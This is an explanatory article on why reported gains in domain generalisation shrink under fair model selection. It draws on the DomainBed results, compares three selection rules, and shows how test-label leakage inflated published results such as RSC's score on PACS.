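# Why gains in domain generalisation shrink under fair model selection: the evidence from leave-one-domain-out evaluation

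## What does a held-out-domain benchmark test?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on a source it has never seen. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods and reported that many of them improve on plain training on the pooled data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). Most of these gains shrink or vanish when every method gets the same tuning, without using the test source's labels. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran fourteen algorithms on seven image datasets and chose settings using examples set aside from the training sources. None of the algorithms beat ERM by more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

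Models trained on one hospital's scans often do badly on another's, and driving systems perform poorly in light and weather missing from their training data. A held-out-domain benchmark measures this kind of failure by training a model on every data source but one and testing it on the one left out.

### Domains, and what the method may see

A domain is one source of data for a task, with its own distribution: photographs, sketches, the scans of one hospital. Domain $d$ supplies $n_d$ labelled examples $(x_i^d, y_i^d)$ from a distribution $P_d(X,Y)$, and all domains share the same set of classes. A loss $\ell$ measures the error on one example, and the expected loss over a distribution is called the risk. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, write the goal as a predictor $f$ with low risk on a test domain:

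$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $P_{te}$ differs from the distributions of all $M$ training domains, and the method has no data from it, so no algorithm can minimise the expected loss under $P_{te}$ directly. Each must assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the test domain, and methods differ mainly in what they assume. The training data alone cannot confirm the assumption.

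Ordinary supervised learning avoids the difficulty by shuffling all the examples and splitting them at random, so that training and test data come from the same mixture. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point to a drawback of shuffling. The handwritten digits behind MNIST, a standard dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the two distributions more similar, but it discarded the information about which features stay stable from writer to writer.

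Their other example is a classifier for cows and camels. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. A network that identifies cows by the grass will do well on a random split of the pooled pictures but fail on a cow at the beach. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training domains but can fail elsewhere. Holding out a whole domain can expose such a shortcut, but only if the correlation breaks in that domain, which it would not in a third country where most cows also stand on pasture.

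Domain generalisation also differs from domain adaptation, where the method uses unlabelled data from the test domain during training. The difference matters because some methods built for adaptation, such as *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016), were later used for generalisation. On Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object in three domains, Deep CORAL reached an average accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for a network without adaptation, but it trained on all the target domain's images, without labels. In domain generalisation, its loss can only compare the training domains with one another, so the earlier gain may not carry over.

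### One evaluation, on PACS

PACS takes its name from its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person). Leave-one-domain-out evaluation makes each domain the test domain in turn, which for PACS means four training runs and four scores. These are the scores that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with ERM, starting from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet:

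| Training domains | Test domain | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| cartoon, photo, sketch | art | 84.7 |
| art, photo, sketch | cartoon | 80.8 |
| art, cartoon, sketch | photo | 97.2 |
| art, cartoon, photo | sketch | 79.3 |
| | average | 85.5 |

Papers compare the number in the last line. No single model achieved it, since each row comes from a different model trained on different data. In practice, the researcher also tries many candidate settings for each row and must pick one without looking at the test domain's labels.

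*Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) defines the average for PACS as $(T_A + T_C + T_S + T_P)/4$, where each $T$ is the accuracy on one test domain. Every domain has the same weight, whatever its size or difficulty. A method that gains three points on sketches and loses one on each of the other domains therefore has the same average as the baseline. Accuracy on photos is already 97.2%, so a one-point gain in the average has to come mostly from art, cartoons and sketches.

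Several of the methods were also designed for a goal other than a good average. Arjovsky and colleagues aim for low worst-case risk, $\max_{e} R^e(f)$, over a large set of possible environments (their word for domains). Leave-one-domain-out evaluation instead averages results over a few domains that happened to be available. A method could therefore improve results on the worst domain, as its designers intended, but lose enough on the easy ones to show no gain in the average.

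The protocol also fixes the number of training domains at $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of domains in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues argue that this alone makes the ranking of methods unreliable. They propose also measuring how accuracy changes when training domains are added and when one set of training domains replaces another of the same size.

### The standard datasets

Most comparisons since 2020 use DomainBed, the software testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their study. It includes seven image datasets:

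| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 6 | 70,000 | 10 | angle of the digit, 0° to 75° |
| Coloured MNIST | 3 | 70,000 | 2 | how colour relates to the label |
| PACS | 4 | 9,991 | 7 | style of depiction |
| VLCS | 4 | 10,729 | 5 | which older photo dataset the image came from |
| OfficeHome | 4 | 15,588 | 65 | style of depiction |
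| TerraIncognita | 4 | 24,788 | 10 | location of the wildlife camera |
| DomainNet | 6 | 586,575 | 345 | style of depiction |

The overall DomainBed score is an unweighted mean over datasets, so DomainNet and PACS count equally, even though DomainNet has almost 59 times as many images.

Coloured MNIST is built so that colour correlates with the label, but the correlation reverses in one domain, where a model that relies on colour fails. In the first preprint of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe that in the other six datasets the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. A sketch of a giraffe, for example, is still labelled as a giraffe. Only one of the seven datasets therefore presents, in a clean form, the problem that methods against spurious correlations were designed to solve.

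### The methods and their strength settings

The main methods all start from the average loss on each training domain,

$$R_d(f) = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell(f(x_i^d), y_i^d),$$

and differ in how they combine these averages or what they add to them.

**ERM** pools the examples and minimises their average loss, with $n$ the total number of examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{M} n_d\, R_d(f)$$

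DomainBed supplies one small batch per training domain at every step, so the domains have roughly equal weight. ERM has no strength setting of its own, but it still needs a learning rate, a batch size, a dropout rate and a weight decay (a penalty on large network weights), and careless choices of these make it a weak baseline.

**Inter-domain mixup** applies ERM to blends of two examples, $i$ and $j$, from different domains:

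$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j, \qquad m \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

A blend of 70% dog photograph and 30% horse sketch gets the label 0.7 dog, 0.3 horse. The setting $\alpha$ controls how evenly the images are mixed. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the mixing weight $m$ is almost always near 0 or 1, so the images stay practically unmixed and the method is effectively ERM. When $\alpha$ is large, the blends are close to half and half.

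**Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_f \; \max_{d}\; R_d(f)$$

The training algorithm gradually shifts weight towards domains with high loss. At each step, it multiplies each domain's weight by $\exp(\eta R_d)$ and then rescales the weights. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and at $\eta = 0$ they stay equal.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed Group DRO for known groups within a dataset, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity faces. With standard regularisation, ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group, because the network had fitted nearly every training example and left no worst-group loss to reduce. With a much stronger weight penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. Stopping training early had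 a similar effect, with Group DRO at 88.3% and ERM at 25.0%.

Sagawa and colleagues had success with penalties of 0.1 on the faces and 1.0 on a bird dataset. DomainBed draws its weight decay from a lower range, $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. The values are not strictly comparable because the two studies use different optimisers, but DomainBed's search may well miss the values at which Group DRO showed its large gains. Early stopping is still possible wherever the selection rule can choose among checkpoints, the saved states of a training run.

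**CORAL** adds a penalty on differences between the features that the network computes in different domains. For two domains $a$ and $b$, with $k$ features and covariance matrices $C_a$ and $C_b$, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_a - C_b \rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squares of all entries. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda_{\text{CORAL}}$ times this penalty; DomainBed's version matches the feature means as well. Sun and Saenko explain why the weight needs care. A network that maps every image to the same point has a penalty of exactly zero and can classify nothing. They chose the weight so that the two losses came out about equal at the end of training.

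**IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. The exact problem is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a substitute. They multiply the model's output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and measure how much each domain's loss would improve if $w$ moved:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{d=1}^{M} \Big( R_d(f) + \lambda_{\text{IRM}}\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R_d(w\cdot f) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

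A gradient of zero in every domain means that the current scaling is the best one for each of them. A model that relies on grass to recognise cows cannot easily achieve this, because how confidently it should infer a cow from grass differs between a country where 80% of cows are on pasture and one where 90% are.

**VREx** penalises unequal losses directly. It comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues:

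$$\min_f \; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_M(f)\big) + \sum_{d=1}^{M} R_d(f)$$

A model with losses of 0.2 and 0.4 on two training domains has a summed loss of 0.6 and a variance of 0.01. A second model with a loss of 0.4 on both has a sum of 0.8 and a variance of zero. For any $\beta$ above 20, the formula gives the second model the lower total, even though it is worse on one domain and no better on the other. This is deliberate, because the first model may owe its lower loss to a shortcut that works especially well in that domain. But if one domain is simply noisier than the other, the penalty makes good predictions worse for no benefit. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this weakness. It also notes that there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM when only the distribution of images changes and the relation between image and label stays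 fixed.

All five alternatives contain ERM, or something very close to it, as a special case:

| Method | Strength setting | Behaves like ERM when | DomainBed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-domain mixup | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ is near 0 | 0.2 |
| Group DRO | $\eta$ | $\eta = 0$ | 0.01 |
| CORAL | $\lambda_{\text{CORAL}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{CORAL}} = 0$ | not listed |
| IRM | $\lambda_{\text{IRM}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{IRM}} = 0$ | 100 |
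| VREx | $\beta$ | $\beta = 0$ | 10 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this is why most methods can at least match the baseline. How often a search tries settings close to ERM depends on its range. The published ranges for mixup ($\alpha$ from 1 to 10,000) and Group DRO ($\eta$ from 0.1 to 10) exclude the defaults, and a code sample in the same paper has a different range for $\eta$, so the printed values are doubtful.

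DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight, $\lambda_{\text{IRM}}$, from between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. Of its 20 random draws, about three fall below 1 and about ten above 100. Mildly and heavily penalised models are therefore both among the candidates, and the IRM score a paper reports depends on which one the selection rule picks.

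## How can settings be chosen when the test domain must stay unseen?

In ordinary supervised learning, a researcher can choose among trained models by scoring them on a random held-out sample. This sample follows the same distribution as the test data, so the models rank the same on both, apart from sampling noise. In domain generalisation, no sample from the test distribution is available, and the model that does best on held-out examples from the training domains may not do best on the test domain.

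Model selection includes choosing settings such as a penalty weight, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also count the choice of training checkpoint and network architecture variant. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved 51 checkpoints in every training run. At that rate, a search over 20 settings would produce 1,020 candidate models for a single test domain.

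Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule can always find the best candidate from the training domains alone. If two checkpoints, $a$ and $b$, classify an image differently, there are two possible test domains that contain only that image, one with $a$'s answer as the correct label and the other with $b$'s. The training data are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule based on them selects the same checkpoint, which is wrong in at least one case. A rule that picks at random can't always be right either, because its odds of picking each checkpoint are also the same in both cases.

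Real test domains are not this arbitrary, and a rule can work well if the domains are related in the way it assumes. But every rule has to make some assumption about how they are related, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in their preprint, call choosing hyperparameters a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model.

### Three rules on one split

DomainBed offers three selection rules. Suppose a dataset has domains A, B, C and D, and D is the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly split each domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). Under all three rules, they report accuracy on the large part of D.

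In **training-domain validation**, the researcher trains one model per setting on the large parts of A, B and C, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on their small parts. With 20 settings, this takes 20 training runs. The rule assumes that test examples follow a similar distribution to training examples. Some theory supports this rule, since the error on a test domain is bounded by the error on the training domains plus a measure of the distance between the test and training domains. But nobody can estimate that distance without data from D.

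The rule is weak when a shortcut holds in all the training domains, because the small parts then contain the same shortcut and models that use it score well on them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, followed IRM, VREx and CORAL through training and found that checkpoints with high validation accuracy did not do well on the test domain.

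Training-domain validation comes in two versions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe pooling the validation data held out from each training domain, so larger domains count for more. Liu and colleagues give each domain's accuracy equal weight. Two papers that use "training-domain validation" could therefore pick different models from the same candidates.

In leave-one-domain-out validation with training domains A, B and C, the researcher trains three models for each setting: one on B and C, scored on A; one on A and C, scored on B; and one on A and B, scored on C. The researcher then retrains on all three domains using the setting with the best average score. This assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from one wider population of domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that population. Zaveri (2026) points out in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*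 that the differences among the training domains may not resemble the difference between them and a new domain.

With 20 settings, this rule takes 60 runs plus the final retraining. "The same search budget" can therefore mean the same number of settings or the same number of training runs, which differ here by a factor of three. Some runs can be reused across test domains. For example, a model trained on B and C can be scored on A when D is the test domain, and on D when A is the test domain. If the 20 settings stay the same throughout, a full evaluation on four domains needs 124 runs instead of 244.

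The inner models also train on one fewer domain than the final model. On Coloured MNIST, which has three domains, this leaves only one training domain for each inner run. The VREx and CORAL penalties measure differences between training domains, so in these runs they are zero whatever their weight, and the inner scores can't be used to choose that weight.

**Test-domain selection (oracle).** The researcher trains one model per setting on A, B and C, as in training-domain validation, but keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the small part of D. This again takes 20 runs. The rule needs no assumption about how the domains are related, but it needs labels from D, which the problem rules out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for reference and say it is not a valid way to benchmark.

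| Rule | Picks the setting with the best accuracy on | Assumption | Runs for 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | small parts of A, B and C | test examples resemble training examples | 20 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | A, B and C, each left out of training in turn | all domains come from one wider population | 61 |
| Test-domain selection | small part of D | none, but requires labels from D | 20 |

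Leave-one-domain-out validation runs inside leave-one-domain-out evaluation, and the two are easy to confuse. Evaluation holds out each domain in turn as the test domain. For each test domain, validation starts afresh and uses only the remaining domains to choose settings. DomainBed repeats the whole search for every test domain, so one PACS average can combine results from four different settings.

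The similar names make one mistake easy to miss. Suppose a researcher runs the outer evaluation for each of 20 settings and publishes the setting with the best average. This is test-domain selection, even though every model was scored on a domain missing from its training data, because the researcher picked the setting using the same scores that appear in the paper.

If a further labelled domain is available, it can be set aside solely for choosing settings. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this to imitate a case where some information is available from a place closer to the eventual deployment. This leaves one fewer domain for training.

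### One method, three scores

The following table uses invented numbers for a method with three candidate settings, x, y and z. The last column shows the score each setting would get on the test domain after training on all the training domains.

| Setting | Training-domain validation (%) | Held-out training domains, average (%) | Test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 96 | 74 | 76 |
| y | 95 | 78 | 79 |
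| z | 93 | 75 | 83 |

The paper reports 76% when settings are chosen with training-domain validation, 79% with leave-one-domain-out validation, and 83% with test-domain selection. The chosen settings differ, but the method, data and trained models are the same in all three cases.

Now suppose a second paper presents the old method under a new name, with the same three settings. Its researchers report 83% using test-domain selection, but for the baseline they quote the 76% that someone else obtained with training-domain validation. The table shows a seven-point gain, although the methods are identical and would score the same under any single selection rule. Mixing the two legitimate rules would also mislead, since 79% against 76% looks like a three-point gain.

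Write $V(c)$ for the score that a rule gives to setting $c$, and $T(c)$ for its accuracy on the test domain. The reported number is

$$T(\hat c), \qquad \hat c = \arg\max_c V(c).$$

If the researcher selects settings by test accuracy, then $V = T$ and the reported number is $\max_c T(c)$. No other selection rule can give a higher number on the same candidates, and adding candidates can raise it but never lower it. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their test scores are normally distributed around 76% with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will average about 77.9%. A baseline with a single setting will average 76%, so the method with the longer search seems almost two points better through luck alone.

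DomainBed's oracle is milder because it selects on the small part of D and reports results on the large part. It also considers only the last checkpoint of each run, while the other rules may choose among checkpoints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore warn that their oracle scores can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. In their experiments, ERM's average was about two points higher with the oracle than with training-domain validation.

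### How test labels get in

The most direct leak is tuning on the test domain's labels. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, give a worked case from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. The method in that paper, RSC, mutes the features that most influence the network's prediction, which forces it to learn from the others. Huang and colleagues tested eleven variants on PACS with a ResNet-18 network, and compared them by average accuracy on the held-out domains:

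| Choice | Options compared | Best option | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features to mute | 3 | those with the highest gradients | 82.91 |
| Share of features to mute | 6 | 33.3% | 83.95 |
| Share of each batch affected | 3 | 33.3% | 84.17 |
| Where to mute | 2 | image regions and feature channels | 85.15 |

The final 85.15% is also the headline PACS result, against 79.94% for the baseline. The outer loop, which should only test the method, was therefore also used to choose settings, a task that belongs in an inner loop. Of the 5.21-point gain, 2.24 points came after the first choice, in steps that selected options by their results on the test domains. A fair rule may have found some of that gain too, but the comparison cannot show how much.

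Huang and colleagues reported this openly as an ablation study (a test of what each part of a method contributes). They then kept the PACS settings for other datasets, which this leak does not affect. On one of them, VLCS, RSC still beat the baseline by 2.67 points.

Arjovsky and colleagues reported the best-known result for IRM, an accuracy of 66.9% on the test domain of Coloured MNIST, against 17.1% for ERM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports that the test domain was used for selection here too: the IRM settings came from a random search that kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. Kamath and colleagues say that this gives IRM a significant advantage. The selection rule does not explain the whole gap, because IRM still had a clearly lower test loss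 when they drew random settings for both methods. Arjovsky and colleagues' paper also includes an experiment on synthetic data, for which they chose the penalty weight on one of the training domains.

Choosing settings on the test set has also been common in the neighbouring field of visual question answering, where models answer questions about images. In the VQA-CP benchmark, the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. The benchmark has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that almost all methods used the test set for model selection. They argue that this does more harm than on an ordinary benchmark. When training and test data are alike, the best settings for one are close to the best for the other, so selecting on the test set gains little. It can gain more when the data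 differ, because the best settings for each can then be far apart.

Some researchers still choose models by their labelled accuracy on the target domain. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares its method with others on VLCS and notes that all the other methods' scores come from models chosen this way, while its own models were selected without target labels.

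Reporting the epoch with the best test accuracy is the same leak, but harder to notice. A researcher may fix every hyperparameter in advance, then plot test accuracy during training and report the peak. With 51 checkpoints, this amounts to choosing among 51 models by their test labels. To prevent this, DomainBed allows only one test query per hyperparameter setting.

Mucsányi and colleagues also count choosing settings after looking at the test images as a less automated form of leakage. For example, someone who sees that the PACS sketches have no colour might decide to turn some training images grey. Such leakage is hard to distinguish from general knowledge, which can lead to the same decision. DomainBed itself converts 10% of training images to greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider it sensible to use prior knowledge on natural images, but rule it out on the synthetic datasets, where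 everyone knows how the domains were made. On Rotated MNIST, for example, rotating the training digits would reproduce the change that separates the domains.

Some papers do not say how the settings were chosen. Readers then cannot tell whether a gain came from the method or from the tuning, though the omission does not prove that the choice was improper.

A careful search can still go wrong if the researcher designed the selection rule while looking at test results. To avoid this, Zaveri developed his rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, where he looked at the test accuracy of all 64 settings, and treated those results only as development evidence. He then fixed the rule before training any models on TerraIncognita and SVIRO, which has ten domains, and tested it on those two datasets.

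### What a paper should specify

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its settings. They regard an algorithm without a selection rule as incomplete, because the assumption behind the rule is part of the solution.

Li and colleagues provide such a rule for data with shortcuts. They train a network to capture whatever identifies an image's domain once its class is known, such as the background. They then pair each validation image with another that has a similar background but a different class, such as a cow on grass with a camel on grass. A model that relies only on the grass gives both the same label and gets one wrong. All the images come from the training domains, but the rule still assumes that features which distinguish the domains should be ignored.

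A selection rule that uses only the training domains can still choose badly. Liu and colleagues tried choosing checkpoints purely by calibration, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On OfficeHome, this picked the network from before training in about 94% of runs, and accuracy on the test domain averaged 2.55%. A network that is almost always wrong can be well calibrated if its confidence is equally low. Their own rule first discards every checkpoint more than half a point below the best validation accuracy, then compares the rest by the quality of their predicted probabilities.

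Another tempting rule is to choose the setting with the lowest training loss, penalty included. This cannot set the strength of the penalty. For a penalty $P(f)$ that is never negative, the smallest achievable value of

$$R(f) + \lambda P(f)$$

can only stay the same or rise as $\lambda$ grows. The lowest total is always available at $\lambda = 0$, which is ERM. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing IRM models at one fixed, large $\lambda$, and wrote that they knew of no principled way to choose it.

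The other recommendation is that researchers label oracle results as such and state how they limited access to the test domain. Without a limit, they could use its labels to train on it. Oracle results can be useful for an unfinished method, since they show whether any of its settings work, but they should be compared only with a baseline that was also tuned with the oracle.

DomainBed allows 20 queries per algorithm and test domain, one for each setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of labelled test images instead, but the results varied too much to be usable. They also mention adding random noise to each reported accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each model on several unseen domains at once, since it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. On DomainNet and NICO++, another image dataset, the advantage of oracle selection shrank as they added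 test domains.

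## What was left of the published gains once every method was tuned alike?

On average, very little of the published gains remained. In the DomainBed study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ERM and thirteen other methods the same networks and search budget. Under training-domain validation, nine of the thirteen scored below ERM, and the best, CORAL, scored 0.9 points above it. Some gains on single datasets survived. Part of the shrinkage also comes from stronger baselines and from averaging.

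### Twenty draws for every method

Six of the thirteen methods were described earlier (mixup, Group DRO, CORAL, IRM, VREx and RSC). Of the other seven, DANN trains the network against a second network that predicts each image's domain from its features, and C-DANN does the same within each class. MMD matches feature distributions, as CORAL does, but uses a different measure of the distance between them. MLDG looks for updates on some training domains that also help on the others. MTL and ARM give the classifier a summary of the domain an image comes from. SagNet randomises image style.

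The seven datasets have 31 domains in all, and each served as the test domain in turn. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random configurations. Each configuration fixed ERM's settings, such as the learning rate, and any that the method adds. They ran the whole study three times, with new configurations, initial weights and data splits each time, so each score is the mean of three complete searches. By their count, they trained 58,000 models.

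On the five datasets of natural images and drawings, every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional greyscale). On the two MNIST datasets, the methods used a small network and no augmentation.

Earlier papers had rarely been this consistent. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) had already described comparisons on PACS as inconsistent and unfair. It noted that papers split off validation data differently, and that results on such a small dataset were sensitive to the optimiser and learning rate.

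Giving every method the same number of hyperparameter draws still favours simple methods. ERM has four settings to search and DANN has about a dozen, so 20 draws cover ERM's search space much more thoroughly than DANN's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that more than 20 draws did not help significantly, but the larger search they present is for ERM on PACS.

ARM averaged 66.1% under training-domain validation, half a point below ERM, and a poor implementation is unlikely to be the reason. Facebook Research's *Welcome to DomainBed* (2020), the guide to the software, credits the ARM code to Marvin Zhang, the method's first author. Poor implementations of the other rival methods could still have made ERM look good, although the VREx and RSC code also came from outside contributors.

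### The selection rule matters more than the method

These are the averages over all seven datasets, in per cent:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain selection (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Inter-domain mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| VREx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
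| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

ERM scores 5.5 points more with the oracle than with leave-one-domain-out validation. No method in the study beats ERM by more than 1.8 points under any one selection rule. Comparing a new method tuned with the oracle against ERM tuned with leave-one-domain-out validation could therefore show a larger gain than any method achieved under a single rule.

More than half of those 5.5 points come from Coloured MNIST. Each dataset counts for one seventh of the average, so a change of $\Delta$ points on one dataset moves the average by $\Delta/7$:

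| Dataset | ERM, leave-one-domain-out validation (%) | ERM, oracle (%) | Effect on the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 36.7 | 57.8 | 3.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 41.4 | 53.0 | 1.7 |
| PACS | 83.0 | 86.7 | 0.5 |
| The other four together | | | 0.3 |

On Coloured MNIST, leave-one-domain-out validation chose ERM models that scored about 50% on two of the three domains, no better than guessing between the dataset's two classes. Without this dataset, the difference between the selection rules shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.9. The difference between the two fair rules shrinks proportionally more, from 3.4 points to 1.5. Much of the 5.5-point difference therefore comes from one synthetic dataset, but the choice of rule still matters as much as the choice of method.

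Most of the remainder comes from TerraIncognita, and over half of that from a single wildlife camera, at location L100. ERM scored 34.4% there with leave-one-domain-out validation and 59.4% with the oracle. That gap alone changes the average over all seven datasets by 0.9 points, as much as CORAL's whole lead under training-domain validation.

### Does nothing beat ERM by more than one point?

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, CORAL is the only method that improves on ERM's average by more than one point, and it does so under only one of the three selection rules. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL scored 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a lead of 1.8 points. Its lead was 0.9 and 0.5 points under the other two rules. The leave-one-domain-out result contradicts the paper's statement that no method leads ERM by more than one point under any of the rules.

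CORAL's average lead of 1.8 points is a weaker exception than it looks. TerraIncognita contributes 0.7 points of this and Coloured MNIST 0.4, and CORAL's scores on both varied a lot between the three repetitions. Its average lead on the other five datasets is 0.9 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

The one-point limit also depends on which datasets are averaged. Under training-domain validation, CORAL ties with ERM on both MNIST datasets, which lowers its average lead. On the other five datasets, CORAL leads by an average of 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues later excluded TerraIncognita from their leaderboards because its results fluctuate so much, and both MNIST datasets because they are partly synthetic and simple augmentation could solve them. On the remaining four datasets, CORAL leads by an average of 1.2 points in the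 original results.

A safer estimate is that the best of thirteen methods led ERM by half a point to two points, depending on the selection rule and the datasets. That lead is still small compared with the gains reported in the original papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

### What the averages hide

The following table shows how far each method was above or below ERM on each dataset, in points, under training-domain validation:

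| Method | Coloured MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| CORAL | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| IRM | +0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −2.2 | +1.5 | −7.0 |
| VREx | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −7.3 |
| Group DRO | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −7.6 |

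Mixup's average is level with ERM's because its gains and losses cancel. On OfficeHome, it beat ERM in all four test domains, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. On DomainNet, it did worse than ERM in five of six, with the largest loss (3.8 points) on real photographs. The choice of model selection rule hardly affects either result. Mixup's gain on OfficeHome is 1.6, 1.3 and 1.6 points under the three rules, and its loss on DomainNet is 1.7, 2.1 and 1.7.

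A paper that tested mixup only on OfficeHome could therefore correctly report a gain of about one and a half points, but it would be wrong to present this as a gain in domain generalisation as a whole. DomainNet has about 1,700 images per class and OfficeHome about 240, so mixup may help mainly when there are few images per class. The study did not test this explanation, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

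Mixup's apparent success on TerraIncognita is less certain. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, it leads ERM by 7.3 points, but 6.3 of these come from camera L100, where ERM did unusually badly under that rule. Under oracle selection, the lead is only 1.4 points.

IRM and VREx, by contrast, fall behind ERM mainly because they do very badly on DomainNet. Their averages are 1.2 and 1.0 points below ERM's, and DomainNet accounts for about 1.0 point in each case. Averaged over the other six datasets, VREx is level with ERM and IRM is about a quarter of a point behind. An overall average of 65% does not show that most of the gap comes from one dataset.

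### RSC on PACS

RSC had the best published result on PACS. In *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, Huang and colleagues reported 87.8% with ResNet-50, compared with 83.3% for a baseline taken from an earlier paper.

Before rerunning other methods, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM with the best published score on each of four datasets. ERM scored higher on Rotated MNIST (98.0% to 97.2%), VLCS (77.5% to 75.9%) and OfficeHome (66.5% to 65.5%), but lower than RSC on PACS (85.5% to 87.8%). On average, it was 0.3 points higher. In their first preprint, ERM had scored higher on all four, because the best PACS score they listed for another method was 84.5%.

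When they ran RSC under the same conditions as ERM, its advantage disappeared:

| PACS, ResNet-50 | RSC (%) | Baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published by Huang and colleagues | 87.8 | 83.3 | +4.5 |
| Rerun, training-domain validation | 85.2 | 85.5 | −0.3 |
| Rerun, leave-one-domain-out validation | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 |
| Rerun, test-domain selection | 86.2 | 86.7 | −0.5 |

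Under training-domain validation, the baseline rose by 2.2 points and RSC fell by 2.6, which more than cancelled RSC's published gain. If only the baseline had changed, RSC would still have been about two points ahead.

Both baselines used ResNet-50, so the larger network cannot explain why one scored higher. Augmentation is one possible explanation. Without it, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM scored 83.2% on PACS, almost the same as the baseline in the RSC paper. But augmentation did not help ResNet-18 on PACS, so the match may be a coincidence.

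Others also failed to reproduce RSC's published score. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports 85.2% from its own implementation with ResNet-50, the same as in DomainBed. With the smaller ResNet-18, it reports 82.4%, compared with the 85.15% that Huang and colleagues published.

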